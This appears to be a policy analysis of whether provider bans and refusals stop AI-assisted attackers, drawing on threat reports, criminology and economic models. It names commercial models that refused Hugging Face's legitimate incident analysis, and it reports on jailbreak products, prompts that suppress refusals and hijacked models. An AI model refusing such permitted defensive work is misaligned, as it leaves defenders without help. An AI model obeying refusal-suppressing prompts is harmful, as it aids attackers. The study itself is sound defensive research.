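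The file names don't show DeepSeek's share of all AI-written malware, because Arctic Wolf found the files with rules that detect traces of AI, including traces specific to DeepSeek. These rules could miss malware if the model left fewer traces or the author removed them. Arctic Wolf could link only 1.4% of the files to known groups or targeted attacks, and attributes most of the rest to unknown or less skilled authors.

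| Who used DeepSeek | Hosted or local? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The hacker in Zhuhai | Hosted by DeepSeek | Configuration files containing the address of DeepSeek's API |
| Malware writers in Arctic Wolf's sample | Probably hosted, in at least some cases | Citation markers from web searches |
| State-linked groups that TeamT5 tracks | Unknown | Scripts and logs that identify the model |

The hacker in the Zhuhai case needed only a hosted service that would not interfere. But news reports often describe such cases as hackers using open-source AI, which can give the impression that publishing the weights made the attacks possible. If DeepSeek began to monitor its customers strictly, the published weights would matter more, because hackers could download them or switch to another company that runs the same model.

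### Malware that contacts a model

Some malicious programs contact a model while they run on the victim's computer. About 8% of Arctic Wolf's files contained code to do this, and about 7% contained keys to AI services. Most of these programs used AI for simple tasks, such as inventing names or writing messages.

*The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026) describes a more ambitious program, which Talos named CLOSEDQUORUM, designed to steal passwords and cryptocurrency wallets from Windows computers. The program queries up to four commercial services (DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Google's Gemini) about what to do next and takes the action that most of them select, with no person directing it. Talos linked the developer to posts on criminal forums about stolen payment cards, but it has not confirmed that anyone has used the program in an attack. The publicly distributed version had dummy keys, so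 it could not have reached the models.

DeepSeek, Mistral and Alibaba, which makes Qwen, all publish model weights, but CLOSEDQUORUM uses their hosted services. Running a model on the victim's computer would be impractical. The malware is 16.4 megabytes, while a model compressed to fit on a gaming graphics card can take about 16 gigabytes, so including one would make the malware about a thousand times larger. Few victims have a computer that could run it. The attacker could instead run the model on a separate server that the malware contacts, but defenders could then look for the server and block it.

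This design gives providers some power over the malware, since they can cancel the keys it uses. But a single provider probably couldn't stop CLOSEDQUORUM, because the program could still query the others.

State hackers have also used hosted models this way. TAO Daily's *Black Hat 2025* describes malware, attributed to the Russian group APT28, that used stolen Hugging Face access tokens to send requests to AI models. Hugging Face mainly distributes open-weight models, so the malware probably used one of those, but the attackers still relied on someone else's servers to run the model.

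### What the market in stolen access shows

The large market in stolen access to closed models suggests that free local models are not good enough for attackers, who would otherwise have little reason to pay. In a separate report, Unit 42 describes "transfer stations", services that resell access to leading models for a fraction of the official price, often through Chinese-language marketplaces. Many use stolen keys, and the key's owner gets the bill. In cases Unit 42 investigated, charges reached nearly $1 million before anyone noticed.

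Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* (2026) reports that sellers sometimes charge 70% to 90% less than the standard subscription price. It mentions one victim who got an unexpected bill of $25,000 and another who was billed nearly $1 million. The second victim may be one of Unit 42's cases. Not all the access is stolen. ITPro's *Cyber criminals are selling discount AI tokens on underground forums* reports that some sellers exploit promotions, such as free credits for new customers and startups, and resell what they get.

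Someone who buys access to a closed model values its advantage at no less than the price. At a discount of 70% to 90%, a $200 subscription would cost $20 to $60. A buyer who pays $20 could value the advantage at thousands of dollars, but the price alone isn't evidence of that, because sellers who steal their supply can afford to charge very little.

The buyer also gets the use of expensive hardware, so stolen access to Claude may be cheaper than renting the chips to run a large free model. A hosted open-weight model is a fairer comparison. DeepSeek's API costs very little and has weak restrictions, so hackers who go to the trouble of getting stolen access to Claude probably do it because Claude is more capable.

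Most of the buyers may not be attackers. Unit 42 says that many are software developers looking for lower prices, and that transfer stations can also supply material for training rival models. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, notes that the trade appears to be mostly in China. Anthropic does not serve Chinese-controlled companies, so even customers with legitimate uses may turn to resellers. The size of the market is therefore weak evidence of how many criminals want closed models.

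Evidence from known attackers is more useful. According to Axios, some of the hackers in the Talos study appeared to be using compromised company accounts and keys. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used a stolen key to Anthropic's models. These hackers could have used a free model but chose a closed one, even though its provider might notice them.

Other criminals pay for a model that won't refuse their requests. Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* describes products such as WormGPT and GhostGPT, which sellers advertise on underground forums as having no content filters. Some are adapted open-weight models, and others pass requests to a commercial model along with instructions meant to get around its safeguards. Intezer rates these products well below the best commercial models. It considers them useful for phishing messages and simple malware, but less useful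 for long attacks that the AI carries out by itself. No legitimate provider monitors the adapted open-weight models, but buyers don't run them themselves, and the criminal who does can read everything they type.

### Hijacked models

Attackers can also take over models that other people have left exposed on the internet. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, describes a decoy that the security company Symantec set up to look like an unprotected AI service. An attacker's software sent the decoy its complete instructions for the model, which were to find targets, steal databases and passwords, and install cryptocurrency miners, for up to 100,000 steps without asking a person for approval. Symantec says attackers who hijack models avoid paying for them, stay anonymous and escape account bans.

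Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* gives three more examples from March to May 2026. Two operators used the company's decoys to power automated tools for breaking into computers, and the third connected a Codex agent with instructions designed to suppress refusals.

How much a provider can see depends on what the attacker hijacks. If it is an open-weight model on a company's own server, no provider receives the requests, and the company may never look at them. The attacker gets nearly the same privacy as with a local model, without needing the hardware to run one. If the attacker hijacks a company's connection to a paid service such as Claude, the provider still receives every request and can block it. But the requests appear to come from the company, so a ban would cut off the company's own access.

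The attackers Symantec described looked for both hosted and local models, and included instructions for getting around a commercial model's refusals. They seem to have been willing to use whatever they found, which suggests that they cared more about cost and anonymity than about having the best model.

Decoys have recorded many probes. Symantec's received more than 127,000 requests. SecurityWeek's *LLMs in Attacker Crosshairs, Warns Threat Intel Firm* reports that decoys run by another company, GreyNoise, recorded over 91,000 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026. Some of these sessions came from people looking for misconfigured servers that could give them access to AI services.

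Most such probes do not lead to an attack with AI. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoys run by Vectoral, a fraud-detection company. They received 426,832 requests in four weeks, but about three-quarters only checked whether a server was working, which version it ran or which models it offered. Only about 6% of the 11,312 addresses sent a request for a model to generate anything. About 33 were used to try to get around a model's restrictions, and Lenhard describes only one of those as a clear hacking attempt. However, the decoys don't record what the same people do with the real servers they find.

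Many of the visitors tested how good the model was, most often with a riddle about sheep whose numbers changed each time so that a canned answer would fail. Others asked for the model's true name. Resellers would have good reason to check which model they had found, and so would their customers, since Unit 42 warns that transfer stations may pass requests to inferior models. People satisfied with any free model would not need such tests.

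### How much local use goes unseen

Investigators can identify a hosted model from the provider's records, from keys and web addresses in malware, or from prompt logs. Local use may leave evidence only on the attacker's own machine, which investigators rarely get to examine. The share of known cases that involve a local model is therefore probably too low, and the size of the error depends on how much harder local use is to detect:

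true odds of local use = observed odds × (chance of identifying hosted use / chance of identifying local use)

Suppose that 5% of the cases in which investigators identified the model involved a local one. This figure is hypothetical because nobody has published a reliable count. If hosted use is twice as likely to be identified as local use, the true share of local use is about 10%. The share rises to 34% if hosted use is ten times as likely to be identified, and to 72% if it is fifty times as likely. All three ratios are plausible, so the same observations could mean that local models are a minor problem or that most attackers already use them.

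The least biased evidence comes from cases where an attacker's whole working environment becomes public, because traces of a local model would be as visible as those of a hosted one. The Zhuhai case comes close to this, and the evidence there pointed to hosted services. Such cases are still an imperfect guide to how common local use is, because attackers who expose everything are not a random sample, and they may have other machines that nobody has found.

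Most of the evidence is also slightly out of date. The Zhuhai session dates from May 2026, and Talos and TeamT5 published their findings in August. GLM-5.3, a downloadable model much better at hacking than earlier ones, had only just come out. If hackers began moving to local models that autumn, these studies could not have detected it.

### Which attackers prefer which models

The evidence that Chinese state-linked groups prefer DeepSeek is fairly strong, since TeamT5 has seen their scripts and logs. It is less certain that groups TeamT5 does not track share this preference, and how the groups access the model is unknown. Some of the groups also use Claude and ChatGPT, apparently because the closed models' extra ability is worth the effort for at least part of their work.

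The Talos logs suggest that independent hackers and ordinary cybercriminals use closed models. That conclusion is reliable for the people in the sample but weak for cybercriminals in general, because Talos looked for the traces that cloud-based tools leave. Novice malware writers also appear to use DeepSeek's chat service heavily, but Arctic Wolf's search method cannot show whether they use it more than ChatGPT. Fraudsters and terrorists have different needs, so evidence about hackers may not apply to them.

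There is little direct evidence about which models Russian and North Korean state groups use. Trend Micro's *Annual APT Report 2025* predicts that they will rely on AI platforms run by others because both countries are struggling to keep up in AI. The APT28 malware fits that prediction, but it is only one example. A well-funded intelligence service could afford the hardware to run GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro privately, and if it did so competently, the model's developer and security companies probably wouldn't find out.

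## Do blocked attackers switch models or give up?

State-backed groups and professional criminals usually carry on after a provider blocks them, while many casual wrongdoers probably give up. Nobody has measured the share of blocked attackers who switch models (s in the earlier formula). The direct evidence is a handful of cases, so any estimate of s has to rely on studies of ordinary criminals, customers of attack-for-hire websites and people who misuse painkillers.

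### A refused plan that went ahead

In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked the model to help plan a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister that month. Takaichi had criticized human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), the user already had six lines of attack in mind, including sending complaints to Japanese politicians from email accounts posing as foreign residents and stirring up anger about American tariffs. The model refused to advise on the plan, and the user paused.

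At the end of October, despite the earlier refusal, the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The report covered five of the six themes, so the operation had apparently gone ahead within about two weeks without OpenAI's model. OpenAI banned the account but does not say whether its owner came back.

The campaign did badly. OpenAI's investigators found its hashtag on several sites, but by late November no video on the YouTube channel they identified had more than four views. The most popular meme on the art site Pixiv had 108 views, and posts on X typically got no response. The user said social media companies removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts in the first few days. The investigators probably missed some posts.

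That failure doesn't show that the refusal worked, because the user's unit did poorly in general. In one update, the user recorded more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of them had over 300 shares or comments. A Russian case from the same publication suggests that better writing would not have helped much. A user connected to the Rybar network generated seven posts with a single prompt, and six of them appeared on different X accounts. The post from an account with more than 600,000 followers got the most views, over 150,000, and the post from an account with 827 followers got the fewest, 57. If audience size matters this much more than the text, AI helps such campaigns little, and refusing to help prevents little harm even if nobody switches to another model.

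The case is also weak evidence of a move to local models. The user's reports described a much larger effort, called "cyber special operations", with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. It relied mainly on open-weight models running locally. One monthly report mentioned experiments with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, which OpenAI could not confirm. But nothing shows that a local model finished the plan ChatGPT had refused to work on. According to the user, the province had 300 operators, and any of them could have finished it by hand. The group already had several tools before the refusal, which blocked the use of one of them for one task.

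### Other attackers who switched or came back

In the clearest recorded case of switching, the hacker in the Talos logs turned to an "uncensored" model after a refusal, and it completed the task without objection. Biasini also describes a model that objected to helping someone who ran denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or internet connection with traffic until it stops working. By then the attack tools already existed, so this person could carry on without any model. A refusal or ban that comes this late can fail to stop the attacks even if s is zero.

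Talos saw just one such switch, and one switch among an unknown, probably small, number of refusals gives no rate.

Several groups have returned after a provider or platform exposed them, including the likely Russian influence operation in OpenAI's October 2025 report. The campaign against Takaichi has links to Spamouflage, a Chinese network that Meta attributed in August 2023 to people associated with Chinese law enforcement and that OpenAI wrote about in 2024. The case of the hacker in Zhuhai is less certain, because they may have chosen DeepSeek before OpenAI disabled the account it connects to the campaign.

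Published cases of AI users who gave up are much harder to find, but this would be true even if most blocked users gave up. A provider can write about a second incident when a blocked user comes back, but it has nothing more to record about a user who quits, or about one who moves to a local model and never makes a mistake that exposes the move. Providers' case studies therefore can't show which of these outcomes is more common.

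### Displacement in ordinary crime

Criminologists have far more data on what offenders do when something stops them. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make a crime harder or less rewarding in a particular setting, such as better security at cash machines. The evaluations contained about 570 observations of whether crime had moved in a particular way, for example to another street or time of day. Of these observations, 26% showed signs of displacement. In 27%, crime fell somewhere the measure did not cover, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits.

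Switching models is most like what criminologists call tactical displacement, in which offenders commit the same crime by a different method. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, researchers had looked for tactical displacement 49 times and found it 11 times, or 22%.

The figures 0.22 and 0.26 are not estimates of s, because they give the share of observations with any sign of displacement, not the share of offenders who moved. If one burglar in twenty moved in every study, and researchers always noticed, displacement would appear in 100% of observations even though s was only 0.05. It would appear in none of them if all the burglars moved to a town that nobody was studying. A subset of 13 studies is more useful because Guerette and Bowers could compare the sizes of the effects. When crime moved to another place, the increase there was smaller on average than the reduction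 the measure had achieved. In terms of the formula, s(1 − g) was usually below 1, so the measures still did some good.

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* explains that two reviewers recorded whether the evidence in the underlying evaluations was "consistent with" displacement, and that many of these evaluations were too weakly designed to show whether it had occurred. *When Crime Moves* adds that researchers often don't report on displacement and that journals tend to favor successful policing projects, so some displacement probably goes unrecorded.

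The review also left out projects that relied mainly on targeted police work, which is closer to what a provider does when it investigates and bans people. Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011) reviewed that kind of work separately in *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives* and concluded that displacement was "far from inevitable". *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, a review of 43 studies of larger areas, also found that displacement was uncommon, so offenders don't seem to have just moved farther than researchers had looked.

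Attackers who use AI probably switch more readily than burglars or shoplifters do. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing notes that even highly motivated offenders need time to scout new territory or learn new methods, but an attacker can often change models by editing one line in a settings file, and can reuse the same prompts. The move is also harder to see, because using a local model is very difficult to detect. The Center warns that researchers may miss displacement when offenders switch to crimes that are difficult to detect.

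Crime studies give good reason to doubt that blocked fraudsters always find another way. When Sweden introduced new identification procedures for checks, check fraud fell greatly, and researchers who looked at a range of other crimes found no sign that the offenders had switched to them.

### When police closed attack-for-hire websites

Booters are websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, often for $10 to $20 a month, to customers who lack the skill to carry them out. Losing a booter is much like losing a hosted model, because in both cases the customer was renting an ability that ran on other people's servers. Police have closed many booters at once, and researchers have counted the attacks before and after.

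*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) counted attacks using decoy servers that attackers mistook for machines they could exploit. It compared each week's count with the number expected from the long-term trend and the time of year. After the FBI seized 15 booter domains and announced three arrests in December 2018, attacks were 32% below the expected level for ten weeks. They were 30% below it for 13 weeks after the hacking site HackForums closed the section where booters advertised. Making booters harder to find thus reduced attacks for at least as long as closing some of them.

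Customers moved to other booters after the FBI's operation closed two of the three largest. As the market recovered, the third ended up with about 60% of it.

A larger operation began in December 2022. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) follows the operators and their customers through two waves of seizures.

| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Booters seized | 48 | 11, nine of them for the second time |
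| Booters that returned | 25 | 11 |
| Median time to return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Effect on the number of attacks | Down 20% to 40%, for six weeks at most | No clear effect |

About half of the operators quit after the first wave, and none did after the second. Eleven booters is a small number, but a simple explanation is that the police aimed the second wave mostly at people who had already restarted. A provider that bans the same network several times may see the same pattern, with the first ban removing the less committed members and later bans falling on those who always return. An s measured after first bans would then be too low for later ones.

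The customers were less persistent than the operators. Sites that returned had 80% to 90% fewer visits than before, even though most had kept almost the same name. Of the roughly 653,000 internet addresses from which people tried to visit a seized booter, 75% tried only one. Some of these people could have gone to a booter that the police had not seized, where Vu and colleagues could not follow them in the same way, and one person may use several addresses, so the 75% is not a measure of how many customers gave up.

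The attack counts allow a rough estimate of how much of the blocked activity came back. Two large booters that survived both waves accounted for over half of the attacks that booters reported. Suppose the seized booters had accounted for 40%. A fall of 20% to 40% in all attacks would then mean that between half and all of the blocked attacks disappeared at first, so at most half moved elsewhere immediately. The total recovered within about six weeks. This estimate probably overstates the effect of the seizures, since attacks often dip around Christmas anyway. The recovery may also overstate how many customers eventually returned, because new customers could account for some of it.

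Small obstacles can deter many of these customers. Collier and colleagues cite work by Brunt and colleagues on vDOS, a booter that could no longer take PayPal payments. Only 11% of its PayPal customers switched to paying vDOS in Bitcoin. The others may have found a booter that still accepted PayPal, but a determined customer would surely have learned to use Bitcoin.

Most booter customers were apparently not determined or careful, since only about 2% of visits to the seized sites came through public proxies or similar services that hide a visitor's address. Their behavior is therefore a better guide to what a teenager with a chatbot would do than to what an extortion gang would do. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* (2025) argues that just turning booters from casual tools for teenagers and gamers into niche services for committed criminals would be a win. Limiting AI misuse to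 committed criminals could also be a win where casual users cause much of the harm.

The comparison is also limited because police could and did seize replacement booters, but they can't seize every downloaded copy of a model. The drop in attacks after a provider blocks an AI user could therefore last even less than six weeks.

### A substitute that was more dangerous

OxyContin is a strong painkiller that releases its dose over 12 hours. People who misused it often crushed the pills to get the whole dose at once. In 2010, the manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, replaced the drug with a version that is hard to crush or dissolve. Misuse fell by about 40% over the next four years, but many people who had misused it switched to heroin.

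Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, tested whether the new pill had caused the rise in heroin deaths. They compared states where OxyContin misuse had been common with states where it had been rare. Any nationwide change, such as a fall in the price of heroin, should have affected both groups. Before 2010, heroin deaths were nearly the same in both. Afterward, they rose fastest where OxyContin misuse had been highest. Alpert and colleagues estimate that each percentage-point drop in misuse caused by the new pill led to 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people. Applied to the whole country, this estimate could explain up to 80% of the rise in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013.

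The new pill had no detectable effect on total overdose deaths. In the formula, s(1 − g) was about 1, so the substitute undid the whole benefit.

Some researchers dispute how much the new pill was to blame for the switch to heroin. *The effects of opioid policy changes on transitions from prescription opioids* calls the findings on causes mixed and cites work that dates the switch to before 2010. Alpert and colleagues acknowledge that heroin deaths rose slightly from 2007. But that earlier rise does not explain why deaths began to climb so much faster just after the pill changed, or why this happened mainly in the states where misuse of the pill had been highest.

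A survey that Alpert and colleagues cite gives a more direct measure of s. Cicero and Ellis asked 153 OxyContin users in treatment programs how they had responded to the new pill. A third had switched to other drugs, usually heroin, and only 3% had stopped misusing drugs. Most of the rest presumably kept misusing OxyContin, since people could still take too many pills and some had learned to defeat the new coating. About eleven in twelve of those who stopped misusing OxyContin therefore switched to another drug, so s was roughly 0.9. This was a small group of heavy users, and occasional users may have been more likely to stop.

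This comparison is a poor guide to most attackers because they aren't addicted. A fraudster who loses access to a chatbot doesn't go through withdrawal and might take up other work. A local model also isn't usually more dangerous to victims than a hosted one, unless the attacker gains more from the lack of refusals than they lose from using a less capable model.

The long-term effects may be more relevant. Alpert told the American Economic Association that reformulated OxyContin might also stop some people from ever starting to misuse the drug. A strict provider could likewise discourage people who have never tried to commit a crime with AI. But Powell and Pacula (2020), in *The Evolving Consequences of Oxycontin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, found that over a longer period the reformulation made illegal drug markets grow. If bans sent enough customers to hosts that don't monitor, those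 hosts could become cheaper and easier to find, and s would rise for everybody. There is no data yet on whether this is happening.

### How ordinary users choose between models

The best public data on demand for language models comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hundreds of models run by many companies. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) used its daily figures from January to April 2025 to see which models lost customers when a new one came out. After Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, clearly fell, but use of DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama did not obviously fall. When Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash, none of its obvious rivals lost customers, so the new model seems to have created extra demand.

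Fradkin studied what happens when users gain an option. These results could suggest that people don't regard different companies' models as close substitutes, but a Claude user who ignores a new Google model might still switch to it if Anthropic closes their account. To measure that, a researcher would need to observe people losing access to models they wanted to keep.

Fradkin also found that popular apps use several models at once. Two coding apps, Cline and Roo Code, sent most of their requests to Claude 3.7 Sonnet but also sent many to Gemini and DeepSeek. These figures combine all of an app's users, so each person may still have used only one model. But anyone using such an app can switch to another hosted model with almost no setup.

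*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analyzed a longer period of OpenRouter data and found that many users moved between models. Even in the most loyal groups, such as people who began using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, only about 40% were still using the model in the fifth month. Some DeepSeek users left and later returned. By late 2025, open-weight models handled about a third of the platform's traffic, though they ran on hosts' servers, not users' own machines.

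Aubakirova and colleagues also plotted each model's price against its use. A 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. At that rate, a model that cost a tenth as much as another would get about 15% more use. They interpret this as a sign that demand depends little on price. This does not necessarily mean that attackers would also stay with the model they prefer when a provider makes it harder to misuse.

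The figure compares different models instead of following one model as its price changes, so it can't support that conclusion. If a good model cost $10, a mediocre one cost $1, and people used them equally, the plot would show no relationship between price and use. But if the good model's price fell to $1, almost everybody might abandon the mediocre one. Better models tend to cost more, and their quality attracts customers who would otherwise be put off by the price, so the comparison hides much of the effect of price. Companies may also charge more for a model because it is popular. Fradkin says researchers would need to see the same model's price change to learn how demand responds.

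Even a good estimate of the price effect would be little help in predicting the effect of a ban. A customer can pay 10% more and carry on as before, but a banned customer loses the model until they find a way back in. Price is also likely to matter less to attackers, since those with stolen accounts pay nothing and a successful extortion can bring in far more than the AI costs. They have more reason than a software company to worry about refusals and about the provider identifying them, and less reason to stay with one supplier for the sake of a contract or a reliable product. This would make them quicker than ordinary customers to change models after a ban.

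### A plausible range for each type of attacker

The ranges below are judgments rather than measurements. They cover the first few months after a first ban and count any substitute, including a new account with the same provider. The last column uses the earlier formula to show how much of the blocked harm stays prevented if the substitute is nearly as good as the original (g = 0.1).

| Type of attacker | Plausible range for s | Blocked harm that stays prevented |
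|---|---|---|
| Opportunists with little skill | 0.1 to 0.4 | 64% to 91% |
| Independent hackers and small-scale sellers of criminal services | 0.4 to 0.8 | 28% to 64% |
| Professional criminal groups | 0.7 to 0.95 | 15% to 37% |
| State-backed groups | 0.9 to 1 | 10% to 19% |

For opportunists, the low estimate of the share who switch models when blocked is close to the 11% of vDOS customers who switched to Bitcoin. The high estimate is well above the 25% of addresses that tried more than one seized booter, because that figure misses customers who went to booters that were still open, and because changing models is easier than finding a new booter. For independent hackers, the best comparison is with booter operators, about half of whom returned after the first wave. Rebuilding an illegal business takes more work than changing models, so the share of independent hackers who switch is more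 likely to be above half than below it.

Professional groups depend on crime for their income and resemble the operators who came back after every seizure. The range stays below 1 because a ban can still cause a group to drop a sideline that was barely worth the effort. State-backed groups have salaried staff with orders to complete the operation, as in the campaign against Takaichi, so they would stop only in unusual circumstances.

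If the substitute is much worse (g = 0.9), these distinctions hardly matter, because blocking still prevents at least 90% of the blocked harm even if every attacker switches.

The share of blocked attackers who move to a local model must be lower than s, perhaps much lower. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing reports that offenders who move usually choose places and methods close to those they already know. A blocked chatbot user is therefore more likely to move to another hosted model than to a local one. But if the other companies all began to catch attackers reliably, more of those who now open a new account would have to choose between a local model and giving up.

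## What is a delay of a few months worth?

When local models will soon be able to do a job, banning an attacker from a hosted model delays the attacker. Suppose criminals with a new hacking capability would do $10 million of damage a month. If they could find fresh victims every month, a six-month delay would prevent $60 million of damage even if defenders did nothing. But if the damage comes from a fixed set of faulty computers, each of which criminals can exploit once, the delay only postpones the damage, except to computers that someone repairs in the meantime.

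Hacking lies somewhere between these cases. New software brings new flaws, but fixing an old flaw protects everyone who installs the fix. Much of the delay's value therefore depends on what defenders do in that time.

### Adaptation buffers and preparation time

The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), calls such a period an "adaptation buffer", a limited time in which people know what bad actors will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare for it. She argues that any given level of AI performance becomes cheaper to reproduce over time. A government can follow the leading developers by watching a few huge computing clusters, but to keep a fixed ability away from everyone, such as helping a novice hack the power grid, it has to watch more and more people with smaller and smaller machines. Toner compares this to an imaginary world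 where a nuclear bomb needs less uranium each year, until the authorities have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land.

She concludes that trying to block access forever would fail and would require intrusive surveillance. She still supports short delays, including the usual lag before an open-weight model matches the best closed ones, if people use the time to prepare. For hacking, she suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, building the newest models into defensive software and planning how to recover from a major attack. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already urged more attention to adaptation, to complement controls on AI capabilities.

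In Toner's account, the buffer starts earlier, when people can clearly forecast a capability, which may be before any model has it. Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* describes a fairly accurate forecast from early 2025, when researchers predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified, the test of repairing software, would rise from about 60% to 87% by early 2026. The leading models at the start of 2026 scored around 80%, and Mythos Preview later scored 93%.

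AISI's "preparation time" starts later than Toner's buffer. It is the period in which defenders with access to the best closed models may act before the same capabilities become available without the same safeguards. By AISI's measurements of hacking ability, this period was four to seven months in mid-2026. Its length can change after a jump like the one in April, so even defenders who foresee a capability may not know how long they have to prepare.

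Toner acknowledges that the strategy may fail. A new technique could suddenly make models people have already downloaded much better at hacking, or infrastructure operators could be very slow to change. She would be pessimistic if several dangerous capabilities arrived within a few years, alongside economic and political turmoil.

### Whom does restriction delay?

A delay can also hurt defenders. Commey examines this problem from the point of view of a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights. The developer can keep access controlled, give selected defenders early access and publish the weights later, publish at once with safeguards, or publish at once with minimal restrictions.

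Sophisticated adversaries who can't get the model look for a substitute, and so do defenders, a scattered group that includes the volunteers who maintain free software. Most opportunists don't look for one, but more opportunists misuse AI when access is easy.

The sophisticated adversaries obtain an adequate substitute at a random time, at a rate of λS per year, and the defenders do so at a rate of λD. A group's average wait is one year divided by its rate. Its chance of having a substitute after t years is:

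1 − e^(−λt)

A group can get a substitute through theft, a rival's release, resold access or its own research. Commey's baseline assumes that adversaries obtain one at a rate of 0.95 per year (λS) and defenders at 0.70 (λD), so adversaries wait about 1.05 years on average and defenders about 1.43. These rates are illustrative assumptions, not measurements.

Commey then adds up how long each group has access, giving less weight to later years. With a discount rate of ρ, the adversaries' advantage under restriction is:

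(1/ρ) × [λS/(λS + ρ) − λD/(λD + ρ)]

This is positive exactly when λS is greater than λD. With the baseline ρ of 0.35, it is 0.18 discounted years, so a restriction meant to hold adversaries back would give them about two more months of access than it gives defenders.

That doesn't settle whether to publish the weights. Commey calculates how much capability publication would add to each group by a given date, compared with restriction:

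q × e^(−λt)

Here q is how useful the model is to the group. If the model is equally useful to everyone (q = 1), publication adds 0.39 for sophisticated adversaries after one year and 0.50 for defenders, because more of the adversaries would have found a substitute anyway. But it adds almost 1 for opportunists, hardly any of whom would have found one. Publication can also help adversaries more than defenders if defenders find substitutes faster. In one of Commey's examples, it adds 3.7 times as much for adversaries as for defenders.

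To rank the policies, Commey combines these effects into a single measure of welfare:

W = ∫ e^(−ρt) × [b(t) − H(t)] dt − I

The benefits b include privacy, competition and resilience. The one-time loss I covers harms from being unable to recall published weights. The harm H includes opportunistic misuse and rises with the adversaries' capability relative to the defenders'. In the full version, a large capability gap does disproportionately more harm than a small one. Defenders' capability counts for more when many independent people take part, because they know different software and can protect systems that a central team would miss.

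In a simpler version, where harm rises in proportion to the gap, Commey derives the adversary speed at which publication becomes better than control:

λS* = ρ × θ / (1 − θ)

θ is the advantage control would have over publication if adversaries could never get a substitute, divided by the harm they could do with permanent access. If θ is 0.5, the threshold is 0.35 a year, so publication is better if adversaries need less than about 2.9 years on average to find a substitute. If θ is 0.75, publication is better only if they need less than about 11 months. The threshold exists only if θ is between 0 and 1. Enough opportunistic misuse raises θ to 1 or above, and control is then better however quickly sophisticated adversaries find substitutes.

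### Can defenders finish in time?

Early access gives defenders a head start only if they finish putting protection in place before adversaries get a substitute and before the general release. Commey gives the probability as:

μ/(μ + λS) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λS)τ))

Here μ is the rate per year at which selected defenders deploy protection, λS is again the rate at which sophisticated adversaries obtain a substitute, and τ is the length of the window in years. The first factor is the chance that defenders would deploy protection before adversaries obtain a substitute if the window never closed. The second is the chance that at least one of the two groups finishes before the window closes.

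In Commey's baseline, defenders need 4.8 months on average (μ = 2.5 per year). With a six-month window, they have about a 50% chance of success if adversaries need six months on average, and about a 59% chance if adversaries need twelve.

| Average time defenders need | Average time adversaries need | Window | Chance that defenders finish first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 months | 6 months | 6 months | 0.50 |
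| 4.8 months | 12 months | 6 months | 0.59 |
| 4.8 months | 6 months | 12 months | 0.55 |
| 2.4 months | 6 months | 6 months | 0.69 |
| 24 months | 3 months | 12 months | 0.11 |

With the first row's values, doubling the defenders' speed helps about twice as much as doubling the adversaries' delay, and four times as much as doubling the window. The last row is Commey's own example of a nearly useless window. It lasts a year, but defenders who need two years on average rarely beat adversaries who need three months. Even with unlimited time, the defenders would finish first only one time in nine.

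### The best policy depends on the assumptions

With all parameters at their baseline values, early access for defenders followed by publication ranks first, and publication with safeguards is a close second. The best early-access window is 1.72 years, but Commey advises against reading that as a recommendation because it is close to the two-year maximum he imposed.

He then varied 13 of the inputs and calculated the best policy for 2,048 combinations. Publication with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, early access for defenders in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3%, and publication with minimal restrictions in 6.8%.

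Commey spread the combinations across ranges he had chosen, without estimating how likely each combination was, so the 18.3% is not the probability that controlled access is right. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of combinations when he narrowed the ranges and in 32.3% when he widened them. The result also depends heavily on how much harm opportunists do. Controlled access was best in 2.5% of combinations in the lowest quarter of the range for opportunistic misuse, and in 38.2% in the highest quarter.

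### What carries over to monitoring

Commey's paper is about publishing weights, but a provider keeps its weights private whether or not it bans a customer. The benefits of open weights and the drawback of being unable to recall them are therefore irrelevant to the decision to ban someone, and his policy shares don't indicate whether monitoring is worthwhile.

The paper also largely assumes that monitoring works. In the baseline, opportunists do only 4% as much harm under controlled access as they would with minimally restricted weights. For that to happen, unless controlled access also deters many of them from trying, the provider would have to stop at least 96% of them, and none of those it stopped could find a good substitute.

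Comparing λS and λD is more useful. Monitoring can give attackers an advantage if it also blocks defenders and the attackers replace the model faster. In July 2026, after an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, commercial models refused to analyze the evidence because it contained real attack commands. Hugging Face completed the analysis with GLM-5.2 on its own machines. It found a substitute quickly, but a small hospital might not.

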